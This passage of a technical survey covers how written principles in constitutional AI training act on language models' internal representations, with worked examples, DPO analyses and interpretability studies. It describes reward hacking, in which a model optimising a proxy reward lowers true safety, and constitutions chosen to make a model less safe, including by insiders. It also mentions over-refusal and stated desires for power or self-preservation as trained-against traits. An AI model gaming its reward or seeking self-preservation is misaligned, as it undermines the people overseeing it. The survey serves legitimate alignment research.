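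| | Untrained | After the helpful principle | After the harmful principle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generation direction | (0.1, 0.995) | (1.05, 1.305) | (−0.7, 1.595) |
| Cosine with $v^*$ | 0.10 | 0.63 | −0.40 |
| Odds for the safer response | 1.1 | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| First-order gain, with $\Sigma$ the identity | – | +0.95 | −0.8 |

Young reports the cosines, but the odds are closer to behaviour because the probabilities depend on the vector's length as well as its direction. The harmful principle leaves the model half as likely to choose the safer response as the other one, which is worse than no training.

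### When the cosine has the wrong sign

The example uses an identity matrix for $\Sigma$, and the result can change completely without it. Keep $v^* = (1, 0)$ and take a principle direction $v_c = (0.6, 0.8)$, whose cosine with safety is a respectable 0.6. Suppose the untrained policy's responses have the covariance

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1.5 \\ -1.5 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Then

$$\Sigma v_c = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 - 1.2 \\ -0.9 + 3.2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} -0.6 \\ 2.3 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \text{gain} \approx -0.6\lambda$$

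Training on this principle makes the model less safe.

Suppose the second axis measures practical detail. At equal detail, the judge gives the safer response a higher score. But it also rewards detail, which varies twice as much as safety across the responses (a standard deviation of 2 against 1). More detailed responses also tend to be more dangerous, as they might when people ask how to make explosives (the covariance between detail and safety is −1.5). The direct reward for safety contributes 0.6 to the gain, and the reward for detail contributes 0.8 × (−1.5) = −1.2, for a total of −0.6. Among the responses the model produces, the judge's score has a correlation of about −0.49 with safety.

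The cosine between two vectors doesn't depend on which responses exist. In this example, a covariance between detail and safety of −0.5 would have left a small gain of 0.2$\lambda$, and below −0.75 the gain would have been negative. A principle direction of $(0, 1)$ is perpendicular to safety, but training on it would still give a gain of 1.5$\lambda$ if detail had a covariance of +1.5 with safety. So without the covariance, a measured cosine between a principle direction and a harm direction can't establish that training on the principle will help.

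### Small steps and large ones

The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate when $\lambda$ is small relative to the spread of rewards. Rafailov and colleagues used $\beta = 0.1$ by default, which gives $\lambda = 10$. That may not be small enough, depending on how decisive the judge's preferences are.

An invented case with three possible responses shows how much can go wrong.

| Response | Probability before training | Judge's reward | Safety |
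|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answer | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Safe answer | 0.499 | 1 | 1 |
| Harmful answer in very reassuring language | 0.001 | 2 | −1 |

Before training, expected safety is 0.50, and the judge's reward has a correlation of 0.98 with safety. With $\lambda = 1$, the best policy under the DPO objective raises expected safety to 0.72. With $\lambda = 10$, the best policy lowers expected safety to −0.96 because it gives the rare third response 98% of the probability. The formula gives a gain of about 2.5 for this case, which is impossible because the safest response scores 1.

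Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, base their definition of reward hacking on this pattern. They call a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward under a base policy, which is essentially Young's condition for a gain. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy lowers the true reward below its level under that policy. In their language-model experiment, a large reward model stood in for the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The true reward started at 16.37. Optimising the proxy without a penalty for drift cut it to 9.16, while the best setting of the standard penalty raised it to 16.81, a small gain compared with the loss without the penalty.

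The same problem affects repeated training. If a model repeatedly judges and trains with an unchanged $v_c$, each round adds another $\lambda v_c$. In the three-response case, ten rounds at $\lambda = 1$ therefore give exactly the same result as one round at $\lambda = 10$. The covariance that guaranteed the first gain changes as the policy changes and eventually turns negative, which contradicts Young's suggestion that safety would rise steadily until it reached a ceiling. Young does warn of a different danger, that $v_c$ itself could drift as training changes the representations.

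### Does judgment have to be better than generation?

Young's abstract states the condition for improvement differently. It says that RLAIF helps when the principle direction correlates with true values better than the generation direction does. The theorem contains no such comparison, and the two conditions can disagree. With $\Sigma$ the identity and all vectors of length 1:

- If $v_c$ has a cosine of 0.3 with safety and $w$ has 0.6, judgment is worse aimed than generation, yet the gain is +0.3$\lambda$.
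- If $v_c$ has −0.2 and $w$ has −0.6, judgment is better aimed than generation, yet the gain is −0.2$\lambda$.

Training adds $v_c$ to $w$ instead of replacing $w$ with it, so the comparison is not the right one. The addition can also make the cosine of the generation direction misleading. In the first case, with $\lambda = 1$ and both vectors on the same side of $v^*$, that cosine falls from 0.6 to about 0.46 even though the component along $v^*$ grows from 0.6 to 0.9. A researcher who looked only at the angle would conclude that training had made the model less safe.

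The comparison is still central to Young's explanation of the original puzzle. Young calls the difference between $\langle v_c, v^* \rangle$ and $\langle w, v^* \rangle$ the *generation–judgment gap*. Young's argument for this gap assumes that only a small fraction $\eta$ of pretraining text concerns values. Predicting the rest dilutes the generation direction, so its match with safety is about $\eta$. A principle directly about harm has a match near 1, so the gap is about $1 - \eta$.

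Young assumes half of this conclusion, that the principle is well aimed, which a sceptic would question. A principle that mentions politeness as well as harm, like the one from Constitutional AI, could easily be poorly aimed. The other half is also shaky, because the share of text about values needn't equal a cosine, and some of that text endorses harm, so it could pull $w$ away from safety.

A gap could also arise without any neglected value directions, because spotting a dangerous instruction in a finished response may be easier than avoiding it while writing one token at a time. Huang and colleagues study tasks with checkable answers, such as proofs, where a model can improve by training on its own judgments because checking an answer is easier than finding one. Young contrasts the hypothesis with their account and thinks values are different because they have no external answer to check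 against. The linear model can't be used to distinguish a gap caused by neglected value directions from one caused by checking being easier than writing.

### A ceiling on what the judge can see

Even a perfectly aimed principle can only use what the representation holds. Young measures this with the *encoding quality* $\rho$, which is the correlation between true safety and the best linear score:

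$$\rho^2 = \frac{\text{variance of } \langle h, v^* \rangle}{\text{variance of } S}$$

At $\rho = 1$ the representation captures safety perfectly, and at $\rho = 0$ it holds nothing about it. The ceiling comes from a simple contest:

1. Draw two responses whose safety is normally distributed around 0 with standard deviation $\sigma_S$.
2. An oracle that sees true safety picks the safer one. On average, its pick has safety $\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$, or about 0.56$\sigma_S$.
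3. A judge with $v_c = v^*$ picks the one with the higher $\langle h, v^* \rangle$. Its score has correlation $\rho$ with true safety, so its pick averages $\rho\,\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$.
4. The shortfall is $(1-\rho)\,\sigma_S/\sqrt{\pi}$, and a less well aimed principle does worse.

With $\rho = 0.8$ and $\sigma_S = 1$, the oracle averages 0.564 and the judge averages 0.451, which is 0.113 less. The judge achieves 80% of the oracle's improvement over picking at random, although its score accounts for only 64% of the variance in safety.

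Young says that the bound extends from this choice to general policies "by standard arguments", but doesn't give them, and the extension isn't automatic. If an oracle and a perfectly aimed principle each train a policy under the same penalty for drift, and scores are normally distributed, their gains are $\lambda\sigma_S^2$ and $\lambda\rho^2\sigma_S^2$. The principle's gain still has a ceiling, but it is 64% of the possible gain instead of 80%, and when $\lambda$ is small the shortfall is less than the minimum given by Young's formula.

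If larger models have a higher $\rho$, they should also have a higher ceiling. Young sees support for this in experiments by Lee and colleagues with Google's PaLM 2. Alignment quality fell by 4% when a smaller version did the labelling, and by another 11% with one smaller still. But a larger model might also interpret the principle better, which would improve the aim of $v_c$ without changing $\rho$. Better wording could fix a badly aimed principle, but it can't recover information that the representation lacks.

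Young's appendix adds a second limit. The *promptable set* contains all the scoring functions that some text could make the model use. If the right function is not in this set, AI feedback falls short of the best result even when the representation captures safety perfectly.

### Harmful constitutions

Young's argument about harmful constitutions also needs scrutiny with respect to the promptable set. Pretraining text includes cruelty and incitement as well as moral advice, so a model plausibly encodes antisocial norms too. Young concludes that some constitutions activate directions that covary negatively with safety, and that training on those constitutions makes a model worse.

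Any space that contains $v^*$ also contains $-v^*$, and a judge that used $-v^*$ would do damage. This is easy to prove, but the proof assumes that some text makes the model judge along such a direction, which is harder to establish. The assumption seems likely to hold for blunt instructions, since a model that can pick the less harmful response can presumably pick the more harmful one if it complies. A model with earlier safety training might refuse or judge as usual.

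An attacker would need access to the training process, so the threat comes mainly from insiders, compromised suppliers and organisations that train their own models. Young considers accidental harm more realistic. Developers might write a principle that asks for authenticity, respect for users' autonomy, or answers that aren't preachy, without noticing that it selects a direction that covaries negatively with safety. The example with detail shows how this could happen even when the principle direction has a positive cosine with safety. Young therefore recommends testing how constitutions affect behaviour, not just reading them.

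### Values with a right amount

In the linear model, more safety is always better, but for many qualities too much is as bad as too little. Young's examples are assertiveness, formality and level of detail. Suppose the value of a response is $-(z-5)^2$, where $z$ is its level of detail and 5 is ideal. A model following a principle that rewards detail would choose correctly between responses with $z = 2$ and $z = 6$, but wrongly between responses with $z = 4$ and $z = 8$. No single direction means "better" in both cases, which Young accepts as a limitation.

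It affects safety training more than Young's examples suggest. If wrongful refusals count as failures, a model can be too cautious as well as not cautious enough. A principle that rewards caution could then improve a reckless model but worsen one that already refuses harmless requests, such as discussing how to kill a Python process.

One way to keep the linear model is to give helpfulness and harmlessness separate directions, as Young also does. Each then has its own gain, $\lambda\langle\Sigma v_c, v_i^*\rangle$. When $\Sigma$ is the identity and the two value directions meet at an angle $\theta$, the principles that improve both occupy a wedge of $180° - \theta$ in the plane they span. At $\theta = 60°$, the wedge is 120° out of 360°, so a randomly chosen direction in that plane would improve both only a third of the time. Young's claim that most constitutions improve both when $\theta$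 is below 90° therefore needs the further assumption that developers' principles already point roughly the right way.

### From the linear model to a transformer

A transformer does have a linear step at its output. Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026) note in *MetaSteer* that for a single next token, the difference in log-probability between two candidates is exactly linear in the final hidden state. The direction is the difference between the two tokens' output vectors, so it changes with the pair of tokens. For whole responses, this relation holds at the first token where the two texts differ, and the rest of the difference in log-probability doesn't follow one fixed direction. Young's generation assumption is much stronger because it requires a single $w$ that scores entire responses to every prompt.

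Young's model also keeps $h$ fixed and lets training change only the direction used to read it, whereas real training updates the weights that produce $h$. Raina, Aggarwal and colleagues (2025) argue in *D-STEER* that DPO acts as a low-rank steering mechanism, which would be close to adding one vector. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* reports that DPO rotates representations and makes preferences harder to separate linearly, which contradicts a fixed $h$.

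The closed form behind $w + \lambda v_c$ also requires that the policy can represent the optimal distribution for the reward. In the linear model it can, because the judge and the policy share $h$. Constitutional AI used a separate feedback model, which may judge by features that the policy lacks. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee, 2025) shows how DPO can lower the average reward when the policy cannot represent the optimum. In the paper's example, the policy has three responses, initially equally likely, with true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The policy's one adjustable parameter can make the first response more likely only by making the second less likely. If most of the data compares the first response with the third, DPO correctly learns that the first is better and raises its probability, which lowers the probability of the second,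 the best response. When $\beta = 2$ and the data contains only that comparison, the average reward falls from 1 to 0.88, although no label was biased.

Real training can also miss the ideal policy. *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) used DPO to train models on preference data meant to make them refuse harmful prompts. On the training prompts, the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and that of Gemma-2B-IT fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses in the pair were refusals. Training made the preferred refusal more likely relative to the other, as the loss requires, but it also made both less likely and compliance more likely. The linear model cannot represent this failure because it assumes that training reaches the optimum.

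The largest gap, which Young acknowledges, is that the model doesn't explain how the words of a principle produce $v_c$. We therefore can't use it to tell from the text alone which direction a principle will select, why one wording works better than another, or which wording is safe.

### Predictions

Young names the first three predictions below as targets for experiments, and the rest follow from the paper's discussion.

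- Principles whose directions match the safety direction better should produce larger safety gains. By the gain formula, the match that counts is the covariance among responses to the same prompt.
- The best result that AI feedback can reach should improve with model size, as encoding quality rises.
- Training on harmful principles should make a model less safe than it was before.
- A larger judge with fewer preference pairs should be able to outperform a smaller judge with more, if encoding quality is the bottleneck.
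- AI feedback should fail for values that pretraining text barely covers, such as new ethical dilemmas, culture-specific norms and norms that changed after pretraining. Human labels should still help there.
- The angle between the helpfulness and harmlessness directions should predict how severely training trades one for the other.

Testing the first prediction requires measuring $v_c$. One could use the method in *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026), which fits a linear readout to a model's judgments between pairs of values. Accurate labels should improve safety whether or not a direction produced them, so a positive result would need careful interpretation. It would support the latent value hypothesis if the measured direction predicted safety gains better than label accuracy did.

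## Evidence that principles correspond to internal directions

The linear model assumes that each written principle makes a language model judge responses along a particular direction. *Constitutional Value Potentials* comes closest to testing this directly. It looks for the directions behind conflicts between values in five instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5 with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, Mistral-7B and Phi-4). The ten values are honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, privacy, autonomy, fairness, wellbeing, non-manipulation, transparency and compliance with the operator's rules.

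The researchers wrote 379 requests that put two values in tension without naming either. One user wants to knock down a wasp nest above the front door that night, which sets harmlessness against helpfulness. Another wants a glowing review of a cousin's café without having been there, which sets honesty against helpfulness. In the main experiments, a system prompt told the model which value to put first, and the researchers ran each request with both orders. A separate judge model, Kimi K2.6, scored from 0 to 100 how well the response preserved each value. The difference between the two scores is the *margin*, so a response that scores 80 for harmlessness and 30 for helpfulness has a margin of 50 in favour of harmlessness.

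### A conflict as the difference of two loadings

For each pair of values, the method fits a linear readout that predicts the margin from the model's activations, which gives one direction per pair. It then finds the axis $u$ that these directions have most in common. Each value $i$ gets a number $\lambda_i$, its *loading*, chosen so that the differences between loadings reproduce how far each pair's direction points along $u$. The predicted margin between values $i$ and $j$ is

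$$m_{ij} = (\lambda_i - \lambda_j)\,\langle u, h \rangle$$

where $h$ is the standardised activation. The method also works with several shared axes, but a second one changed AUROC by at most 0.017.

Suppose the harmlessness–helpfulness direction extends 0.6 along the axis and the privacy–helpfulness direction extends 0.4. If helpfulness has a loading of 0, harmlessness has a loading of 0.6 and privacy has 0.4. The predicted harmlessness–privacy direction is then 0.2$u$, even though no harmlessness–privacy labels were used to derive it. To test such predictions, the researchers left out one pair at a time and built its readout from the remaining pairs.

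The composed readouts predicted whether a response would violate the stated priority, with a mean AUROC of 0.69 to 0.81 across the five models, on 9 to 12 pairs per model. The researchers computed AUROC separately for each order of priority, so a readout couldn't score well just by detecting which instruction was in the prompt.

With a single axis, a readout's ranking of responses depends on the sign of the loading difference but not its size. In Qwen2.5-14B, for example, the loadings of honesty and privacy differ by only 0.007, but the AUROC for that pair is 0.93. The result is therefore good evidence for a shared axis, but weaker evidence that each value has a meaningful position on it.

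These readouts also used activations averaged over the finished response, so they could reflect the text that the judge scored. The study has no text baseline for this test, but it compared the composed readouts with a refusal direction. The readouts did better by 0.07 to 0.15 in three models and had no clear advantage in the smallest.

A separate test compared activations with a text classifier, but it also used labels from the target pair. Before the model had written anything, activations at the last token of the prompt predicted violations with an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.88, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for a classifier that counted words and word pairs in the prompt. With the full response available, the activations scored 0.87 to 0.92 and the classifier 0.83 to 0.86, a much smaller gap. Prediction from the last prompt token also carried over to requests with no stated priority, where the activations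 scored 0.73 to 0.79 and the text classifier was near chance.

### Steering between values

To see whether the directions affect behaviour, the researchers intervened at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-7B. They fixed the activation's component along a direction at a chosen value $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + (\alpha - u^{\top}h)\,u$$

Here $u$ is the unit direction being tested. A positive $\alpha$ should favour one value and a negative $\alpha$ the other. The *swing* is the mean margin at the positive setting minus the mean margin at the negative one, so it is at most 200 points.

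Across eight pairs, directions composed without the pair's own labels produced a mean swing of 42.8 points, compared with 59.0 for directions fitted to the pair and 3.2 for random directions. All eight composed directions shifted the results the intended way, though the effect was small for honesty against wellbeing. The study reports no uncertainty intervals for these swings. It used only one random direction per pair, and some of these had large effects.

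The researchers also applied each pair's direction to other pairs. In 86% of the 90 combinations, the swing went the intended way and exceeded 10 points. An axis fitted to all the pairs together worked about as well as each pair's own direction, with mean swings of 52.1 and 50.4 points respectively. If each value had its own direction, a direction for privacy against autonomy shouldn't have such a large effect on honesty against helpfulness.

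### What the shared axis separates

The study's results were weakest for conflicts between two protective values, such as honesty, harmlessness, privacy and fairness. The directions for these conflicts had absolute cosines of 0 to 0.32 with the shared axis, compared with cosines of 0.33 to 0.65 for conflicts with helpfulness or autonomy, and their readouts were correspondingly worse.

The composition can fail, and privacy is an example. Only one of the original ten pairs, privacy against autonomy, connected privacy to the other values. Loadings from those ten pairs ordered honesty and privacy wrongly in 88% of resampled datasets for Qwen2.5-14B and 85% for Mistral. Adding more pairs helped, but it can't help when a direction lies almost entirely off the axis, as the fairness-against-privacy direction does in two of the models. The Qwen models also clearly favoured one side less often in conflicts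 between protective values (46% of responses) than in the original ten pairs (81%).

The axis may mostly separate holding back from giving users what they ask for. It isn't simply the refusal direction, because the two had a cosine of only 0.3 to 0.5 in Qwen2.5-7B, and removing the refusal direction left most of the predictive signal. But principles about harm and privacy could select much the same direction, so a high cosine between a principle direction and a harm direction might reflect general restraint. A good control would test whether an unrelated protective principle matches the harm direction equally well.

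These experiments don't test preference training, because they supplied the priorities in the prompt and left the model's weights unchanged. The readouts also predict how another model scores the tested model's responses, whereas Young's principle direction concerns the verdicts a model gives when it acts as the judge. Measuring that would require fitting the readout to activations recorded while the model compares two finished responses.

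### Models trained on 58 principles and on 15

In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained models on written principles but measured only the models' behaviour. They used *odds ratio preference optimization* (ORPO), which trains a model to imitate the preferred response while penalising the odds of the dispreferred one. Unlike DPO, ORPO needs no reference model.

Their baseline was a version of Llama-3-8B already tuned with ORPO. They trained two copies of it on 11,230 conversations from Anthropic's harmlessness data. One copy used principles drawn at random from the 58 in an Anthropic constitution, and the other used a subset of 15.

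Kyrychenko and colleagues chose the 15 principles by linking those that led to correlated verdicts on the same conversations, then keeping the ones that were stable and not redundant. When they did this with a larger set of 185 principles, the verdicts fell into six clusters. Many differently worded principles therefore produce similar preference signals, at least when Llama-3-8B is the judge.

Each trained model and the baseline then answered 300 prompts from the harmlessness test set. Llama-3-8B chose between the trained model's answer and the baseline's, judging by one principle at a time. The first six rows below give the trained models' win rates, where 0.5 means no preference. The last three rows give scores on safety benchmarks.

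| | 58 principles | 15 principles | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All principles | 0.455 | 0.459 | – |
| Non-aggression | 0.627 | 0.633 | – |
| Caution about medical advice | 0.620 | 0.633 | – |
| Respect for human rights | 0.343 | 0.307 | – |
| Humanity first | 0.247 | 0.243 | – |
| Ethical sensitivity | 0.233 | 0.210 | – |
| Jailbreak resistance (higher is better) | 0.580 | 0.679 | 0.447 |
| Resistance to misuse (higher is better) | 0.700 | 0.688 | 0.493 |
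| Exaggerated safety (lower is better) | 0.420 | 0.390 | 0.560 |

Kyrychenko and colleagues report win rates above 0.55 on negatively framed safety principles, which tell the judge what a response should avoid, and below 0.35 on positively framed, abstract ones. This is only a tendency. In the 58-principle model, negatively framed principles have eight of the ten highest win rates and positively framed ones have eight of the ten lowest. However, the principle with the lowest win rate, ethical sensitivity, is negatively framed. With 300 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 0.03, so 0.55 is hard to distinguish from chance.

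Surprisingly, both models lost to the baseline on average when judged by the principles, even though they were safer and showed less exaggerated safety. A weak judge may partly explain this. In a separate test, Llama-3-8B applied each of the 185 principles to human preference data, and its choices matched people's preferences only 57.8% of the time on average.

Kyrychenko and colleagues suggest that models handle concrete rules better than abstract ones. Another possible explanation is that all the training data concerned harm, which may have made the models more restrained in general. That would raise their scores on non-aggression and lower their scores on friendliness (0.257 and 0.233). It would also fit the shared axis in *Constitutional Value Potentials*, but testing it would require activations from before and after training.

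Framing had the opposite effect when Llama-3-8B used the principles to judge human preference data. Positive framing raised the odds of agreeing with people's choices by 27%, which would raise an agreement rate of 55% to about 61%. So wording a principle in a way that produces better labels will not necessarily make the trained model satisfy it more often.

### Specific and general principles

Abstract principles had looked more promising in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, a 2023 Anthropic study. Its cleanest comparison was between two 175-billion-parameter preference models trained on the same questions and response pairs. The models differed only in the principles used to label those pairs. One set of principles targeted five traits, such as a stated desire for power or self-preservation. The other consisted of nine ways of asking which response was better for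 humanity.

The general principles did almost as well as the specific ones on some traits. They did worst on a stated desire for self-identity, where the preference models chose the harmless answer nearly 60% of the time. This is unsurprising, since it isn't obvious why such a statement would be bad for humanity. The general principles worked for detecting these traits only at 175 billion parameters, where results were sharply better than at 52 billion. Smaller preference models trained on them could still detect ordinary harm fairly well.

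That size threshold comes from 2023 models, and later work doesn't settle whether it still holds. The low win rates on abstract principles in *C3AI* look consistent with it, but they come from an 8-billion-parameter chat model rather than a preference model, so they don't replicate the comparison. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) discusses the result from a legal perspective and notes that vaguer principles are harder to apply predictably, but reports no new test.

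In *Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning*, Bell, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show that models of 7 to 32 billion parameters can learn to apply unfamiliar principles. They trained five models to draft a response, criticise it against a list of principles and revise it. When the principles were absent from training, a judge preferred the revised responses to those from ordinary system prompting in 82.5% to 94.7% of comparisons. The models write out their criticism before revising, so a principle can affect the final answer through that text. Their success is therefore no evidence that each principle has its own internal direction.

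### One label, several principles

Even if each principle had its own direction, preference labels might not identify it. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user writes, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" One response says it doesn't speak "whatever language that is" and asks for English. The other, which is longer, asks what the two unknown words mean. The annotator preferred the longer response. An observer might infer a principle that favours detail, but the annotator's stated reason was the shorter response's tone, which seemed "a little snarky".

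In the linear model, many directions can explain the same preference label. Suppose the first entry of a representation measures detail and the second measures courtesy, and the preferred response is one unit higher on both. The difference between the responses is (1, 1). A detail principle (1, 0) and a courtesy principle (0, 1) both explain the label, as does any other direction with a positive dot product with (1, 1). A pair in which the more courteous response is less detailed, with a difference of (−1, 1), would distinguish the two principles. Real activations have thousands of entries, so ruling out every alternative takes a far more varied set of pairs. If detail and courtesy have different covariances with safety, the two explanations also predict different safety gains.

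Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, had language models infer principles from three preference datasets, then tested how well those principles could reconstruct held-out labels. Principles from the original procedure recovered 64.5% of the labels and those from a refined procedure recovered 65.5%, although different procedures can produce substantially different lists of principles.

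The same principles can also produce different labels. A language model that read a whole list of principles agreed with a majority vote of the individual principles on that list only 73% of the time. Different models applying the same principle to the same pair of responses agreed on the better one in 73% of cases. The same model agreed with itself in about 81%, so much, but not all, of the disagreement is noise. A principle direction therefore depends on which model interprets the principle and, when there are several principles, on how that model combines them.

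### When principles vote

*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) distinguishes three cases for a pair of responses: the principles all favour the same one (consensus), favour different ones (conflict) or favour neither (indifference). Consensus should be the easy case, because *Pareto optimality*, a basic axiom of voting theory, requires that if every voter prefers one option to another, the combined ranking places that option higher.

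Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) proved in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* that the usual way of fitting a linear reward can violate this axiom, even when every voter's preferences are linear. They had human voters in mind, whereas Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat each principle as a voter in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. They note that the counterexample needs only two voters.

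In the version below, the first axis measures technical detail and the second measures courtesy. A helpfulness principle has the direction (1, 1), so it rewards both. A caution principle has the direction (−1, 0), so it penalises detail. Two thirds of the labels follow the helpfulness principle and one third follow the caution principle. The six responses form three nearly identical pairs, and the training data compares every response with every other. The last column gives each response's score under the linear reward that best fits the labels in the Bradley–Terry model. This reward has weights of about (0.46, 0.02).

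| Response | Detail, courtesy | Helpfulness score | Caution score | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | (2, 1) | 3 | −2 | 0.94 |
| $a'$ | (1.99, 1) | 2.99 | −1.99 | 0.93 |
| $b$ | (1, 1) | 2 | −1 | 0.48 |
| $b'$ | (0.99, 1) | 1.99 | −0.99 | 0.47 |
| $c$ | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $c'$ | (−0.01, 0.02) | 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.004 |

Both principles prefer $c'$ to $c$, because it has slightly less detail and more courtesy. The fitted reward prefers $c$.

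This happens because of the 12 comparisons between responses from different pairs, where the principles always disagree. The labels favour $a$ over $b$ exactly as often as they favour $b$ over $c$, so the best fit makes those two gaps in reward about equal. Any weight on courtesy would widen the gap between $b$ and $c$ but not the one between $a$ and $b$, so the best fit puts almost no weight on it. The principles agree only on the comparison between $c$ and $c'$, which are so close together that this comparison barely affects the fit.

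Hollender and Kraiczy describe the effect as a limited budget. Disagreement stops the reward vector from growing, and long or common differences between responses take up most of the budget. They prove that the axiom can still fail for more flexible rewards, including polynomials of any fixed degree and small neural networks with bounded parameters.

The violation arises because the labels record only which response won, so a gap of 0.01 counts as much as a large one. Adding the principle directions together does not cause it. Their weighted average here is (1/3, 2/3), which ranks $c'$ above $c$, and an average of directions always preserves a unanimous preference. Graded labels like those in Constitutional AI should reduce the problem, because when all the gaps in score are small, the logistic function is nearly a straight line and the best fit to graded labels is close to the average. This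 benefit is lost when judges give near-certain verdicts.

Other remedies don't require changing the labels. Ge and colleagues construct a voting rule that always respects unanimous preferences. Hollender and Kraiczy recover Pareto optimality with ordinary loss-based training, under suitable assumptions, when the comparisons cover all directions uniformly and the differences between responses have equal length. Real preference data is unlikely to meet these conditions, but the result suggests that developers could reduce Pareto violations by choosing or reweighting the pairs. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) checks for these violations on both synthetic and real preference data, which *C3AI* and similar studies don't do. Its algorithm for fitting a linear reward produced fewer violations than the standard Bradley–Terry fit.

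## What preference training changes inside the model

Preference training could make a model safer by changing how it represents harm, so that harmful text is more clearly separated from harmless text, or by changing how the model acts on the representation it already has. Most published studies can't show which happened, because they compare a base model with a finished chat model, which has had SFT as well as preference training. Only a few experiments isolate the effect of DPO.

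### DPO and toxicity in GPT-2

*A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that isolated the effect of preference training by applying DPO directly to GPT-2 medium, a 355-million-parameter model with no chat training. The harm studied was toxic language in the model's continuations of a text, so the experiment did not involve refusal.

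Their method splits each MLP layer into *neurons*, of which GPT-2 medium has 4,096 per layer. The layer's output is a weighted sum:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i m_i v_i, \qquad m_i = g(k_i \cdot x)$$

Neuron $i$ adds a fixed direction, its *value vector* $v_i$, to the residual stream, scaled by its activation $m_i$. The activation depends on how well the incoming vector $x$ matches the neuron's *key vector* $k_i$. The function $g$ keeps positive inputs nearly unchanged and shrinks negative ones towards zero.

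Lee and colleagues trained a probe that told toxic comments from non-toxic ones with 94% accuracy on held-out comments. They then selected the 128 value vectors with the highest cosine similarity to the probe. Many of these promoted swear words or insults. Subtracting one of them from the last layer's activations cut the average toxicity score on 1,199 provocative prompts from 0.453 to 0.305.

The DPO training set had 24,576 pairs of continuations to Wikipedia sentences. In each pair, the preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the other was its output when steered towards toxic text using the toxicity probe. Training converged after about 6,000 pairs and cut the toxicity score to 0.208.

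The toxic value vectors remained after DPO, and every set of weights had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its pre-DPO version. But many tiny changes in earlier layers added up to a shift in the residual stream, which activated the toxic neurons less because it matched their key vectors less well. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had learned an offset that bypasses toxicity without removing it. To confirm this, they multiplied the key vectors of seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised toxicity back to 0.458 with no loss of fluency.

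This last test shows that the toxic neurons can still produce toxic text when amplified, but it does not show that DPO reduced toxicity by lowering their activation.

### Small changes to most neurons

Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested that explanation in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* using *activation patching*. They ran the original model with chosen neurons' activations set to their average values in the DPO model. If DPO works by reducing the activations of toxic neurons, patching those neurons alone should reproduce most of its effect. They repeated the experiment on three larger base models, again without an SFT stage. The table gives toxicity scores from a different classifier than Lee and colleagues used.

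| Model | Original | After DPO | 256 most toxic neurons patched | Four groups patched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.210 | 0.465 | 0.139 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.245 | 0.482 | 0.260 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.191 | 0.455 | 0.138 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.241 | 0.488 | 0.278 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, but only about 3% in Llama and 2.5% in Gemma.

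The rest comes from small shifts in neurons throughout the MLP layers. A neuron's contribution to toxicity is its activation multiplied by its value vector's component along the probe, and either can be negative. For example, a neuron with a component of −0.5 and an activation of −0.2 adds 0.1 to toxicity, even though its value vector points away from toxicity. Raising the activation to −0.1 halves that contribution. DPO lowered the activations of neurons whose vectors point towards toxicity and raised those of neurons whose vectors point away. Neurons of each kind can start with a positive or negative activation, which gives four groups.

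Patching all four groups of neurons roughly reproduced DPO's effect, and exceeded it in two models. This comparison makes the explanation look stronger than it is, because Yang and colleagues grouped only neurons whose contribution to toxicity had fallen, leaving out the 42–48% whose contribution had risen. DPO's effect is the small net reduction left after the increases partly cancel the decreases.

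The evidence still supports the learned offset from the GPT-2 study, but not the idea that it mainly targets a few toxic neurons. Yang and colleagues suspect that spreading the change so thinly makes safety fragile, since a disturbance anywhere in the network could bring the toxicity back, but they didn't test this directly. They also measured toxicity along a single direction, and found that in GPT-2 medium one neuron can reduce toxicity along one direction while increasing it along another.

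### Writing a refusal

We can't tell from toxic continuations whether a model recognises a harmful request. To study this recognition, Weng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses*, compared 18 pairs of base and instruction-tuned models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. They trained probes on what each attention or MLP module adds to the residual stream, to distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

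Harm was already decodable in the base models, and post-training didn't systematically raise AUROC for either attention or MLP updates. In all 36 models, attention updates gave a higher average AUROC than MLP updates, with the largest gap in early layers. Adding an early attention update to the residual stream also made harmful and harmless prompts easier to separate, whereas adding an MLP update made little difference.

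The lack of improvement is weaker evidence than it looks. If wording alone puts a base model's score near the maximum, as it may in OLMo 3, the score can rise only slightly even if the model gets better at recognising harm.

To measure refusal, Weng and colleagues read an intermediate activation $h$ as if it were the model's final one, by passing it straight to the output layer. This gives a probability for every possible next token. They compared a list of refusal words $\mathcal{R}$ with a list of compliance words $\mathcal{C}$:

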